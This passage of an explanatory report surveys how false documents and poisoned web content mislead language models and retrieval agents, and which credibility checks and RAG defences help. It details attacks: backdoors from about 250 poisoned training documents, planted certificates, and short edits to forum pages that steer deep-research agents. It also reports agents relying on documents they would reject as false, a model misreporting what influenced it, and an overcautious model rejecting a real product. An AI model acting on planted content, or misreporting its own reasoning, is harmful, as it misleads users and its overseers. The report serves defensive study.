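Later training on the true facts restored the models' direct answers but not always their decisions. When the false statements had replaced the true ones, corrected models preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of comparisons but picked it in only 10.8% of games, slightly below the 12.5% expected from random picks. When the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones, corrected models still picked the true capital in 82.7% of games. A firm whose store contains both the laboratory's refusal and the false approvals resembles the second case, provided the refusal gets into the training data. The correction experiments used only one model, and the researchers could attribute the drop in correct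 picks to the false training only in the replacement version.

### What a model keeps from a false story

Tian and Rizoiu also trained a Qwen3.5 model on real misinformation from Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. The posts reported more than 180 arrests for arson in New South Wales. According to the police, 183 people had faced legal action of some kind, and 24 of them were charged with deliberately lighting fires. One hundred passages from the posts made up 1.76% of the training text. The researchers then asked the model for summaries, opinions and public briefings on the fires.

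In 15 of 36 answers, the model asserted that there had been arson arrests, compared with 3 after training on corrected posts and 1 after training on unrelated text. Thirteen of the 15 answered questions that did not mention arson. Seven gave the original figure, 183, and the others gave numbers such as 13 or 133, so a search for 183 would have missed more than half of the false answers.

In a further test, the researchers varied the number and the wording separately. Passages that gave the correct figure of 24 but described "arrests for arson" still led to false claims of arrests in 58.3% of answers. Passages with the inflated figure but accurate legal wording led to no such claims. A model trained on the sealant files might likewise retain the approval but not the certificate number or test date. The study covered one family of claims and one model, with three training runs per condition,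 so the percentages are rough.

Other researchers deliberately implant claims by training a model on many generated documents that treat an invented fact as true. They want to learn whether the model treats the claim as it treats other facts or has only memorised a reply. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum and colleagues, 2025) is one such study. According to Tian and Rizoiu, these studies test whether the model uses the claim in other tasks, accepts its indirect consequences, and keeps to it when challenged. For the sealant, the first test might involve having the model write a parts list for a drinking-water system, the second asking it whether the product could go in a school's water tank, and the third presenting it with the laboratory's objection. A model that repeated the approval but failed all three tests would still mislead a site manager who asked directly, while one that passed them would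 spread the error into plans and orders where nobody had asked about approval.

A widely quoted result on training data concerns backdoors rather than false claims. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 tampered documents could create one in a language model. IT Pro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* quotes Anthropic's conclusion that success depends on the number of tampered documents, not their share of the training data. The attack worked equally well on larger models, which had trained on far more clean text.

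The experiment measured a malfunction in response to a trigger, so it doesn't show how many documents would make a model believe a false claim. An unusual trigger hardly occurs in ordinary text, so the clean documents contain almost nothing that would teach the model a different response to it. A false claim about a well-known subject competes with every true statement about that subject in the training data, so the share of documents containing it might matter a good deal. A claim about an obscure sealant has less competition and could need fewer than 250 documents. The bushfire experiment doesn't settle whether share matters, because its 100 passages were also a sizeable share of a short training run.

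## Checking a single document: text, stated source and outside evidence

A false claim is hard to trace once it has reached an agent's memory or weights, so a firm has good reason to examine files at upload. A credibility check automatically scores or filters documents by how much they should be believed. For a single file, it can use the text, the stated source and evidence from outside the store.

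### The writing

The text alone can expose a careless falsehood. A sealant's certificate might carry a test date later than its date of issue, cite a standard for a different kind of product, or report a result without describing the test method. A checker can find these faults without knowing anything else about the sealant. But if there are none, the checker has learned only that the document is complete and consistent, which it could be whether the stated result was "approved" or "not approved".

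Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *VEX-Bench*, measured how loosely a text's appearance relates to its truth. They asked seven language models for 5,880 misleading articles on 60 topics in fields such as health, finance and public safety. The models refused some requests, and the results cover only usable output. Another model, GPT-5.2, rated each article from 1 to 5 on five qualities: how many checkable claims it made, how much harm it could do, how credible its sources looked, how closely it resembled real journalism, and how much work it would take to verify. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then searched the web to check whether the claims were accurate and the people and organisations existed.

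Articles whose sources looked credible were no more likely to contain claims that the agent could support, although they named more real people and organisations. Two human readers rated 100 of the articles and agreed more closely on how credible the sources looked than on any other quality. People recognise the signs of a credible source reliably, but those signs are little help in judging whether the claims are true.

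When the models invented an article from nothing, they tended to combine real institutions, such as government agencies, with made-up experts and contacts. Altered versions of true articles kept the original's institutions and structure, and so inherited its credibility. In the group of altered articles closest to the originals, the agent could still support 83% of the claims, only 14 percentage points less than in the true versions.

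A checker that gives a whole document one score will tend to pass an altered document. If somebody changes one of the forty statements in a laboratory report, 97.5% of the report is still accurate, but the changed statement may be the only one the site manager needs.

### The stated source

A checker that relies on the stated source has to establish that the source is reliable and that it really wrote the file. *AuthorityBench* tests the first ability on five open-weight models with 8 billion to 32 billion parameters. The models ranked websites and well-known names by authority. The researchers compared the website rankings with PageRank, which gives a site a high score when other important sites link to it, and the name rankings with the number of Wikipedia language editions that have a page on the subject. A rank correlation of 1 means that the two rankings match exactly, and 0 means that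 they are unrelated.

| What the models ranked | Number in the collection | Measure of authority | Best rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Websites | 10,000 | PageRank | 0.75 |
| Films | 10,000 | Wikipedia editions | 0.90 |
| Basketball players | 10,000 | Wikipedia editions | 0.89 |
| Songs | 2,000 | Wikipedia editions | 0.53 |

When two websites were more than five levels apart on a ten-level PageRank scale, four of the five models picked the higher one at least 97.9% of the time from the names alone. The fifth often failed to answer in the required form. When the sites were less than two levels apart, the same four were right only 24% to 52% of the time, no better than guessing. Such a model could probably tell that a national laboratory deserves more trust than an anonymous blog, but not which of two mid-sized suppliers does.

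Showing the models some text from each website raised their accuracy on the close pairs to between 64% and 84%, but usually made them worse at ranking whole lists. When Llama 3 8B scored ten sites together, for example, the correlation fell from 0.66 to 0.27. The researchers suggest that long extracts draw a model's attention to style and away from the source. If so, a checker should probably judge the source before it reads the document.

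Both measures also give higher scores to well-known sources. The researchers acknowledge that some official websites have low PageRank scores because few pages link to them, and that a respected specialist can rank below a popular news site. A small laboratory that tests sealants may be the best authority on the question and still score lower than the manufacturer.

Judging sources nevertheless improved the models' answers when the sources were genuine. The benchmark includes 120 yes-or-no questions on subjects such as medicine and current affairs, each with ten web pages of mixed quality. The models scored each page from its web address alone and answered from the highest-scoring pages. All five models became more accurate, and the largest gain was from 58% to 77%. Selecting pages by relevance instead made four of the five less accurate than using no filter.

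The web addresses in this test came from a search engine, and the owner of a lifestyle blog can't publish a page at a hospital's address. Contributors can type any source they like on an uploaded file, so the gains would carry over to uploads only if the firm recorded each file's origin itself.

Unknown sources are a different problem because they may have no published rating. Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, collected 611 claims for which a web search returned both supporting and opposing pages. They looked up each page's publisher on Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news outlets. Some publishers had no entry, so a language model wrote background notes on them from web searches. Adding these notes brought no clear improvement over using the expert ratings alone. A roofing subcontractor with six employees has no entry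 on any such list, and a web search may find little beyond its own advertising.

People don't reliably fill this gap either. The human annotators in the same study rated as trustworthy about 70% of the misleading outlets that the website flagged as unreliable.

### Evidence from outside the store

A checker that looks up the sealant in the laboratory's own register can find out whether the laboratory certified it, even if the certificate is a skilled forgery. Outside evidence is therefore the strongest of the three kinds, provided it exists and the checker can access it.

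A model's prior knowledge is outside evidence too, but it helps mainly with well-known facts, such as the name of a capital city.

Private facts often have no public record to check against. Suppose a file gives €9 a cartridge as the price the firm now pays under a new agreement. The checker can't confirm this online, but could do so in the firm's purchasing system if it had access. Findings from a site inspection are even harder to check. A report might describe a pipe joint as dry on Tuesday, and by Friday the joint may be behind a wall. The checker might find the inspector's visit in the firm's calendar, but only the inspector could confirm what she saw there.

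The agent that Huang and colleagues used could search only public information. As they expected, the articles rated hardest to verify also had the largest share of claims for which it found too little evidence either way. The highest difficulty rating describes claims that need a specialist or unpublished data to check. Most of the methods for producing articles scored higher for difficulty when the models invented a story than when they altered a true one. Anyone who holds the original of an altered article can find the change by comparing the two. To make this comparison for a laboratory document in its store, a firm would need to keep the laboratory's first copy.

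When an automated check returns "too little evidence", neither blocking the file nor letting it through works well as a general rule. A firm that blocks every unconfirmed file will lose most of its genuine prices, minutes and inspection reports, because no public source mentions those either. But letting every unconfirmed file through leaves the firm with no protection on the subjects where its agent most depends on the store.

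Checking an article also costs about twelve times as much as generating one, with averages of 17.86 and 1.45 US cents. The ratio ranged from about 4 to 169 depending on which model wrote the article, mostly because some models write so cheaply. At the average price, a firm could check 10,000 files for about $1,800, which many firms could afford. Staff time spent on claims that the agent couldn't resolve is likely to cost more.

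### What to do with a credibility score

The simplest way to use a document's score is to filter out everything below a threshold. Prompting keeps every passage and puts its score beside it in the prompt. *CrAM*, a method from Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025), instead uses the scores to adjust the model's attention to each passage.

Attention is the mechanism by which a language model combines information from different parts of its context. For each word it processes, the model assigns weights to the words before it, and a larger weight means more influence. CrAM first rescales the documents' scores:

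scaled score = (s − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score),

where s is the document's own score. It then multiplies the attention weights on that document's words by the scaled score, and adjusts all the weights so that they again add up to 1.

A model calculates attention in many separate units called heads, 1,024 of them in Llama 3 8B. Deng and colleagues used 100 sample questions to measure how much changing each head lowered the probability of the false answer, then applied CrAM only to the heads with the largest effects. In one test, the model answered 36.9% of questions correctly with this method, compared with 22.4% when every head was changed. Because the method alters the model's internal calculations, a firm can use it only with a model it runs itself. Customers of a hosted model are usually limited to filtering and prompting.

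The researchers gave each model four genuine Wikipedia passages and one false article written by GPT-3.5. They ran the test once with perfect scores, 10 for genuine passages and 1 for false ones, and once with scores that GPT-3.5 assigned. The table shows the share of exactly correct answers from Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions. Without the false article, that share was 33.1%.

| Method | Perfect scores | GPT-3.5's scores |
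|---|---|---|
| No defence | 16.0% | 16.0% |
| Prompting | 29.9% | 24.2% |
| Filtering | 33.1% (only genuine passages remain) | 26.6% |
| CrAM | 36.9% | 30.7% |

One false article among five passages halved the share of correct answers. With perfect credibility scores, CrAM raised the share above its level without the false article. Deng and colleagues suspect this happened because many of the false articles named the correct answer in order to deny it, which gave the model a clue. A false certificate for the sealant might contain no such clue. The benefit of putting the scores in the prompt also depended heavily on the model. On the older Llama 2 13B, perfect scores raised correct answers only from 11.9% to 12.5%.

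CrAM's scaling always gives the lowest-scoring passage a score of 0, even when the checker rates every passage as credible. If four passages score 9 and the laboratory's refusal scores 8, the selected heads give the refusal no weight. Because the method compares passages with each other, the highest-scoring one keeps its full weight even if all of them are false, as can happen in a flooded store. A filter could at least remove them all, and the agent could then say that it has no reliable information.

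Ge and colleagues' results support giving the model a description of each source. The table shows their scores for two models on sources that experts had rated. Because 486 of the 611 claims were false, a model that called every claim false would have been right 80% of the time. The table therefore uses macro-F1, which gives true and false claims equal weight.

| Use of source ratings | Llama 3.1 | Mistral |
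|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1 | 70.8 |
| Remove pages from poor sources | 66.3 | 71.0 |
| Rank passages partly by source rating | 62.8 | 67.8 |
| Describe the source beside each passage | 68.0 | 73.1 |

Filtering made almost no difference, and ranking passages by the ratings lowered the scores. The most reputable source doesn't always have the most relevant passage, and a strict filter can remove evidence that would have shown the model what the dispute is about. The researchers add that reducing a detailed description to a number loses information. Even describing the source raised scores by only about 2 points.

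### How much depends on the scorer

Perfect scores show what a method could achieve if somebody had already identified every false document, which is the hard part in practice. *ReliableRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests several methods with both perfect scores and scores from a language model, which shows how much worse each method performs when the scorer makes mistakes.

Their questions require facts from more than one document, so one error can spoil a chain of reasoning. The researchers added one false document per question. Their own method splits documents into short statements made up of a subject, a relation and an object. A language model considers whether the subject and object exist and whether the relation between them holds, and then rates the statement from 0 to 10. The system ranks statements by

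reliability = α × relevance + (1 − α) × credibility,

and builds its chain of reasoning from the best ones. The table gives the share of exactly correct answers from Llama 3 8B on HotpotQA, with two versions of the new method.

| Method | Perfect scores | Model's scores | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 48.4% | 38.5% | 9.9 |
| Filtering | 49.9% | 38.6% | 11.3 |
| CrAM | 50.8% | 33.4% | 17.4 |
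| ReliableRAG, version TBS | 53.4% | 40.3% | 13.1 |
| ReliableRAG, version SBS | 55.1% | 32.3% | 22.8 |

Every method still did better than no defence, which gave 19.3%. The method that did best with perfect scores did worst with the model's scores. The best and worst methods were 8 points apart when using the model's scores, while switching from perfect scores to the model's lowered each method's result by 10 to 23 points. A firm would therefore gain more from a better scorer than from a better method of using the scores.

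CrAM did better than filtering in Deng and colleagues' test with GPT-3.5's scores, but worse here. The two tests used different questions and scorers, so their results don't directly contradict each other. CrAM's scaling may make it more sensitive to scoring mistakes, since a small difference between two scores can cancel the influence of a genuine passage that a filter would have kept.

Jiang and colleagues got the best results with an α of 0.4, which puts 60% of the weight on credibility. They used perfect credibility scores, so a scorer that makes mistakes may deserve less weight.

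The scoring step also can't check a claim that depends on a private fact. In one of the paper's examples, a statement makes Albert Einstein the first winner of the Nobel Prize in Physics. Einstein and the prize are both real, so the scorer needs information about who won first to detect the error. In a statement that the sealant is approved for drinking-water pipes, the sealant and the pipes are real too, but the scorer has no information about the approval. Splitting the document into smaller statements isolates the doubtful claim but doesn't supply the missing fact.

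### The MIRAGE defence for long answers

A long answer may contain dozens of claims, some well supported and some not. Eletter, Zeng and colleagues (2026) designed *MIRAGE*, a defence for such answers. Chen and colleagues used the same name for an unrelated attack that places a single false document in a store.

The defence treats each sentence in the retrieved passages as a claim. A small language model compares claims from different passages and decides whether they support or contradict each other. The system also searches for evidence against the leading claims. It then scores each claim:

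score = log(1 + n) + α × trust in the website + β × relevance,

where n is the number of other claims that support it, and α and β are weights. Next, it removes claims that conflict with the rest. If few contradictions remain and the surviving claims come from enough different websites, the agent answers from those claims. Otherwise, it ignores the passages and answers from prior knowledge.

To test this, the researchers had GPT-4o mini insert factual errors into genuine passages. The table shows results with GPT-4o mini as the answering model, averaged over four collections of questions. The score, out of 100, measures how well evidence supports the claims in an answer. Without passages, the model scored 75.9. The last column shows how often the system accepted the passages.

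| Passages | Ordinary RAG | With the defence | Passages accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| All genuine | 85.3 | 87.6 | 87% |
| Half altered | 53.9 | 83.4 | 49% |
| All altered | 39.9 | 78.0 | 0% |

When every passage contained errors, the defence rejected them all, and the model scored close to the 75.9 it achieved without retrieval. The protection in that case came almost entirely from the model's prior knowledge. If asked about a firm's private facts, an agent relying on the same fallback would guess or, at best, admit that it doesn't know.

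The method assumes that true claims recur across sources while false ones contradict each other. That assumption suits passages altered separately, but flooding produces false files that agree with each other. If the system read all twenty files about the sealant, each approval would have 17 others supporting it and each refusal would have one. With natural logarithms, the first term of the score would be 2.9 for an approval and 0.7 for a refusal. Each refusal would also contradict the eighteen approvals, so the system would probably remove the refusals and find no contradictions among the remaining approvals.

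The search for contrary evidence might find the refusals again, but the agent would have to weigh them against the same eighteen files. The requirement for several websites could still block the approvals, but uploaded files have no website, and a developer who counted accounts instead would find six. Eletter and colleagues acknowledge that coordinated false claims repeated across sources may look trustworthy. Agreement between documents needs to be assessed separately from the evidence in any one of them.

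### Why a good checker still leaves enough false files

Suppose a checker catches 90% of false files and wrongly flags 5% of true ones. If a firm runs it on 10,000 files, of which 100 are false, the checker flags 90 of the false files and misses 10. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 true files. Only about 15% of the 585 flagged files are false.

This happens because true files greatly outnumber false ones. If p is the proportion of all files that are false, d the proportion of false files the checker catches and f the proportion of true files it wrongly flags, then

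share of flagged files that are false = dp / (dp + f(1 − p)).

The table keeps the checker the same and changes only the number of false files.

| False files among 10,000 | False files flagged | True files flagged | Share of flagged files that are false | False files missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 450 | 67% | 100 |
| 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% | 10 |
| 10 | 9 | about 500 | 2% | 1 |

An employee who spent ten minutes on each of the 585 files would need almost 98 hours to review them. Most of that time would go to genuine documents, and a reviewer who has just cleared twenty in a row may clear the next one too quickly. Deleting flagged files automatically would avoid this work but remove 495 true documents, some of which could be the only correct source on their subject. A plainly written refusal from the safety office might also look less credible than a polished certificate, and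 so have a chance of being flagged well above 5%.

The ten missed files make up only about 0.1% of the remaining files, but a search selects passages by subject. If all ten concern the sealant and both refusals survive, the earlier crowding formula gives a 32% chance that a search returning five passages will include neither refusal. If the ten concern different questions, one false file per question may still be enough, as the single-document attacks showed.

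The checker would miss 1.8 of the eighteen false certificates on average. If it judged each file independently, it would catch all eighteen with probability 0.9¹⁸, or about 15%, so at least one would get through 85% of the time. But files with similar wording tend to get similar scores. In the extreme case, where all eighteen get the same verdict, the checker would catch them all 90% of the time and miss them all the other 10%.

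Both calculations assume that the 90% detection rate applies to these files. A firm would normally measure that rate on false documents it already knows about. A contributor who writes certificates to get past the checker, or who can see which uploads are rejected, may produce files that the checker catches much less often.

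## Why agents rely on documents they could recognise as false

An agent reading a document to find an answer may rely on a claim that the same model would reject in a separate credibility check. Several experiments have found this gap, but its size varies widely, and part of it comes from differences in the evidence the models could see.

### Documents that five models had rejected

In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether deep research agents rely on documents they could recognise as false. These agents plan an investigation, run many searches and write a long report. The researchers took 100 tasks from an existing benchmark and had a language model invent a false conclusion for each. One task asked how to model an electric field around a catalyst, and its false conclusion said that a chemistry program had a new feature that solves the problem. They checked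 all 100 conclusions against authoritative sources and confirmed that they were false.

The language model then wrote documents supporting each conclusion in four styles, attributed to fifteen made-up institutions at three levels of authority. Five models with web search judged every document. If any of them found a document's central claim to be real, the system rewrote the document and submitted it again. The final collection held 5,933 documents, all of which the five models had unanimously classed as misleading.

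The researchers placed some of these documents in the material searched by two open-source agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each running on three models. They counted a report as adopting the false conclusion only if it endorsed that conclusion as its own. No report did so without the false documents, but 54.7% did when a single one was added, averaged over the six combinations of agent and model. A language model scored the reports, and its scores matched human judgements on 99.7% of a sample of 300.

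The five verifiers included all three models that ran the open-source agents: DeepSeek-V4 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B and Intern-S1-Pro. The same model therefore rejected a document as a verifier but relied on it as an agent. The other two verifiers, GLM-5 and Kimi 2.6, ran none of the agents. Zhu and colleagues also tested Google's commercial product Gemini Deep Research, but its model was not a verifier, so the results show how often it adopted false conclusions but not whether it could have recognised the documents as false.

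The unanimous rejection also doesn't measure how often the verifiers catch false documents, because the researchers kept only documents that all five had rejected. Nor does it show how often the verifiers would reject a genuine document. Such mistakes were likely, because the researchers told the verifiers to count a claim as misleading if a search found nothing to support it. Under that rule, they would also reject the safety office's refusal of the sealant, since no public page mentions it.

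The verifiers searched the public web, which did not contain the false documents, while the agents' search results included them. An agent that looked for confirmation could find another false document. The experiment shows that these models could reject the claims when they were asked to check them and their search results were free of the false documents. It doesn't show how much each of those two conditions contributed to the gap between the verifiers and the agents.

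### Authority, style and timing

The table shows how the adoption rate changed with the number and presentation of the false documents. Agents could receive up to three false documents, except in the first and third rows. The documents looked like academic papers from prestigious institutions unless otherwise noted.

| False documents | Six open-source combinations, average | Gemini Deep Research |
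|---|---|---|
| One | 54.7% | 27% |
| Three | 61.0% | 54% |
| Five | 58.3% | 50% to 56% |
| Medium-authority source | 57.7% | 46% |
| Low-authority source | 46.2% | 8% |
| Blog style | 53.0% | 41% |
| News style | 44.0% | 34% |
| Social media post | 37.5% | 28% |

In the open-source agents, adding documents after the first raised adoption only a little. Their position in the search results mattered even less, with adoption at 66.2% when they came first and 64.5% when they came last. The number of documents had more effect on Gemini, whose adoption rate doubled between one document and three. Zhu and colleagues could not alter Gemini's web search, so they supplied the documents through its interface for local files and left the web search on. Of their tests, this one is the closest to a user uploading files.

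Gemini also responded strongly to the named source. The researchers kept the quality of the writing the same at every level of authority and changed only details such as the publisher's name and web address, so the fall from 54% to 8% was caused by details that a contributor to a document store could choose. The effect of style is harder to interpret because the papers ran to at least 1,200 words and the posts to at most 300, so some of the papers' advantage may come from their length.

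Timing had the largest effect in the open-source agents. The adoption rate was 40.5% when the false documents appeared in the first search and 85.5% when they appeared after the last search, just before the agent wrote its report. An agent that reads a false claim early may later find contrary evidence or fill its notes with other material. It may also give more weight to the most recent text. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave search agents true documents that answered a slightly different question. Accuracy fell by 5.9 percentage points on average, and the effect was stronger when those documents appeared later.

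If the same holds for agents inside firms, the order of their searches matters. An agent that searches the web first and the firm's own store last would read the false sealant certificates when they are most likely to mislead it.

### How often other agents were misled

Other studies report anything from no adoption to nearly total adoption. *SafeSearch* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) added one unreliable page to ordinary web search results and ran 300 test cases on 17 models and three agent designs. Sixty of the cases concerned misinformation, and the rest covered other risks such as advertising and prompt injection. On the misinformation cases, GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, gave the harmful answer 96.7% of the time when it received a single set of search results. The rate was 90.6% when the model could run up to three searches of its own, and 77.2% in a deep research agent. Across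 all five risks, the lowest rate was 4.6%, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it could run its own searches.

Dong and colleagues also used GPT-4.1 mini as a separate filter that read the search results first, and it caught 44.2% of the unreliable pages. As an agent with one set of results, the same model had given a harmful answer in 90.5% of all cases. If both figures cover the same cases, they must overlap in at least

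44.2 + 90.5 − 100 = 34.7%

of them. In about a third of cases or more, the model would have identified the page as unreliable if asked, and relied on it anyway. But it missed more than half of the pages even when judging them was its only task, so the title of this section applies to only some false documents.

*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) found much lower rates than Zhu and colleagues when it measured how often agents endorse a product or service promoted by manipulated pages. It tested 13 models on 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, replacing up to three of the top ten search results. Endorsement ranged from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. A new brand has to compete with real ones that the model already knows, whereas no web page contradicts the claim that an invented software feature exists.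 This may explain the lower rates, although the models and agents also differed.

Gemini 3 Flash's endorsement rate rose with the number of apparently distinct sources, from 39% with one to 55% with two and 77% with three. Up to three copies of a single source had about the same effect as one. This is more sensible than the response to repeated tables that Schuster and colleagues measured, but it would not protect the sealant store, because the model treated the sources as separate even though the researchers had fabricated them all. Eighteen certificates naming different laboratories would probably increase endorsement in the same way.

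An attacker can also succeed by altering a page that agents already use. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, found that agents repeatedly retrieved the same few forum threads and videos for different questions on a topic. They simulated adding about 13 words to one such page to promote an invented product or business, and tested three open-source agents running GPT-4o mini. The altered text reached the agent in 57% to 76% of runs, and 38% to 51% of the resulting reports then named the invention. When the agents read entire forum threads and the addition made up less than 4% of the text, that second share was 30% to 53%. Naming a product is a weaker effect than adopting a claim about it, so these rates are not directly comparable with those of Zhu and colleagues.

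The models did apply some judgement. The short addition got an invented roadside assistance firm into 45% to 100% of the reports, but an invented cryptocurrency into only 0% to 30%. Each figure rests on a small number of reports, but the researchers suggest that an unknown cryptocurrency arouses more suspicion. Automated filters for strange-looking text would not have helped, because the added passages were more fluent than ordinary forum posts. Zhang and colleagues could not test the attack on commercial products without publishing false content, so they only counted how often those products cited user-generated pages. Such pages made up 12.1% of Gemini Deep Research's citations and 0.4% of those of OpenAI's equivalent.

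### The task does not ask for doubt

Agents rely on false documents partly because users who request a report don't ask them to check whether the sources are real, but telling agents to check does not solve the problem. Zhu and colleagues told DeerFlow to treat retrieved information as unverified and to qualify or omit important claims that lacked primary or independent support. Adoption fell from 60–76%, depending on the model, to 37–57%. A similar prompt from Chen and colleagues lowered endorsement from 31.4% to 24.6% on Gemini 3 Flash and from 17.4% to 6.1% on MiniMax-M2.7. In *SafeSearch*, a reminder about unreliable websites was largely ineffective.

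Missing instructions therefore explain some of the adoption, but a good deal remains unexplained. Part of the rest may come from training that teaches models to be wary of commands rather than statements. Chen and colleagues hid text in web pages where a human reader would not see it. On Gemini 3 Flash, hidden commands led to endorsement in 2.3% of cases, and hidden false statements did so in 18.2%. Each test had only 44 questions, so the difference is between one case and eight, which is suggestive at best.

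A more sceptical model can also reject real products. Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model with no endorsements in the main test, to recommend add-ons for OpenClaw, a real open-source assistant. Even without false pages in the search results, it gave no useful answer to any of ten requests, and in eight it wrongly rejected OpenClaw or its add-ons. GPT-5.4 mini answered all ten properly, but it recommended an invented add-on every time after the researchers inserted false pages. In a wider test with three assistants, GPT-5.4 mini accepted 17 of 18 invented add-ons, the larger GPT-5.5 accepted 16 and Claude accepted none.

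An agent as wary as Claude was here would be less likely to be misled by the false certificates, but it might also refuse to use the laboratory's report. Many of the documents a firm stores describe things that are as unfamiliar to the model as an invented product.

### Summaries may drop caveats

Agents that run many searches often condense what they read before writing a report. As with saved memories, this can remove details that cast doubt on a claim.

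The evidence is weak that losing caveats during summarising causes much of the adoption of false conclusions. WebThinker compresses documents into a memory and writes its report section by section, while DeerFlow passes what it retrieves more directly to the final writing step. If lost caveats were the main problem, WebThinker should adopt the false conclusion more often. It adopted it less often, in 55.0% of reports compared with 67.0% for DeerFlow, although the difference was statistically significant for only one of the three models. False documents also had the greatest effect when they arrived just before writing, when the agent had the least summarising left to do.

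Zhu and colleagues suggest that compression may also weaken or discard false evidence. But in WebThinker's runs with DeepSeek-V4 Pro, they found false material that the agent had stored in its notes early on and reused in its report. None of these experiments compared the same agent with and without caveats in its notes, so it is unknown how much lost caveats contribute to agents' reliance on false documents.

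### Agents stop before checking

There is better evidence that agents accept a direct answer and stop looking. *DRNOISE* (2026) tests this with 100 tasks that agents can solve using ordinary business records. In one task, the agent must find which supplier had a current safety certificate and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No single record names the supplier, but two separate sets of records lead to the same answer. In the second half of the test, the store also contains one plausible summary that names the wrong supplier.

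Four capable models solved 82% to 96% of the tasks without the summary and 1% to 26% with it. With the summary, GPT-5.4 averaged 4.5 searches, down from 7.1, and retrieved a complete set of records in 16% of tasks, down from 45%. It still found at least one genuine record every time, which it could have checked the summary against.

A simple model shows how early stopping can defeat an otherwise competent agent. Suppose that refuting a false claim takes m further searches, and that before each one the agent stops with probability s and accepts the claim. Then

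P(false answer) = 1 − (1 − s)^m.

If the agent has a 20% chance of stopping before each search (s = 0.2) and needs five searches to refute the claim, it gives the false answer 67% of the time, even if it always accepts a refutation once it finds one. If it needs only one search, it gives the false answer 20% of the time. Allowing the agent more searches makes no difference if it chooses to stop.

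*SafeSearch* tests that last point. When GPT-4.1 mini could decide how often to search, raising the limit from three searches to nine left the rate of harmful answers at about 74%. When it had to use every search, the rate fell from 49.9% with three searches to 36.7% with nine.

*DRNOISE* also tested which changes to GPT-5.4's instructions and evidence would restore its accuracy. The false summary was present in every row of the table, and the last column covers tasks that the model had solved without it.

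| Change | Correct answers out of 100 | Correct answers that became the false one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 84.0% |
| General instruction to verify | 28 | 69.1% |
| Instruction to check summaries against records (two versions) | 67 and 64 | 19.8% and 21.0% |
| One set of records replaced by a genuine report stating the answer | 63 | 35.8% |
| All records supplied directly, with no searching | 91 | 8.0% |

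The last row shows that the model could usually reconcile the evidence when it had all of it. The most effective instructions described the kind of trap used in the test, so they would probably help less against a different kind. The genuine report is a more practical remedy, and its effect supports the earlier suggestion that a firm should write plain documents on dangerous questions. Presentation also mattered, but its effect was limited. Attributing the false claim to a tentative forum post lowered the 84.0% figure to 54.3%, while attributing it to an official audit barely changed it, at 82.7%.

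Stopping early cannot explain every failure. In two of the three runs the researchers examined closely, GPT-5.4 gave the false answer after its searches had returned explicit evidence against it.

### A checker that searches the same store

If agents don't check their sources while working, a second agent could check the finished report. Zhu and colleagues built one for DeerFlow, using the same model as the original agent. It picks out the claims that matter to the conclusion and searches for evidence on each. It keeps claims the evidence supports, corrects those it contradicts, and qualifies or removes the rest.

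| Defence | Adoption rate across three models |
|---|---|
| None | 60% to 76% |
| Verification prompt | 37% to 57% |
| Checking agent | 20% to 58% |
| Both | 15% to 62% |

Using both defences worked best for two of the models. For Intern-S1-Pro it did worse than either alone, with a rate of 62%, against 57% for the prompt and 58% for the checking agent. The researchers attribute this to the checking agent searching the same mixture of genuine and false documents as the original agent. In the sealant case, it would look for evidence that the product is approved, find several of the eighteen certificates and mark the claim as supported.

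The checking agent was explicitly asked to judge claims, as the verifiers were, and ran on models that had served as verifiers, yet it left many false conclusions in place. The most obvious difference from the verifiers is that its search results included the false documents. This suggests that asking an agent to judge claims is not enough when the evidence comes from the same store.

A credibility check may also be weaker when the same model writes the answer and rates it. Chen and colleagues had models rate the credibility of their own answers to consumer technology questions from 0 to 1, and had a separate model that had no information about the manipulation rate the same answers. Answers that endorsed the promoted product received an average of 0.61 from the models that wrote them and 0.30 from the separate model. For the other answers, the ratings were close, at 0.80 and 0.75. Asking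 an agent what persuaded it is no more reliable, since models in the GroupQA experiment misreported which document had influenced them, and the source preferences that models state often differ from those they act on.

### Tests on newer models

Few published experiments test this problem on models released in the second half of 2026. The closest is Bronder's study of Claude Opus 5, in which the model made no errors when it could look up the answer in a reliable source. The task was simple and had one obvious place to check, so the result doesn't show whether the model would keep searching through a store of conflicting files.

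*NIBench* (2026) tests Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on brain-imaging research, with no planted documents. The models had to decide whether data supported a claim, contradicted it or left it undetermined. Each was right 73.1% of the time, but their mistakes differed. Claude reached a definite conclusion without enough evidence 18 times, compared with 7 for GPT-6 Astra, and withheld a justified conclusion 11 times, compared with 22. If these tendencies carry over to document stores, Claude would be more likely to tell the site manager that the sealant is approved when the evidence is insufficient, and GPT-6 Astra would be more likely to tell her that the question is open when the laboratory has settled it.

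## Comparing documents with one another: voting, reliability scores and copied sources

An agent that can't check a document against outside evidence can still compare it with the rest of the store. Some methods treat agreement between documents as a sign that they are true. Others treat very close resemblance as a sign that somebody copied or mass-produced them. Documents written honestly and documents written to deceive can both show either sign, so these methods work well only when the system has some information about where the documents came from.

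### Answering from each passage separately

A model usually reads all the retrieved passages together, so a false passage can influence how it reads the true ones. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents a defence called RobustRAG that prevents this. It splits the passages into groups, by default one passage each, and the model answers the question separately from each group, so a false passage can change only its own group's answer. If a group contains nothing relevant, the model replies "I don't know". The system ignores those replies and combines the remaining answers.

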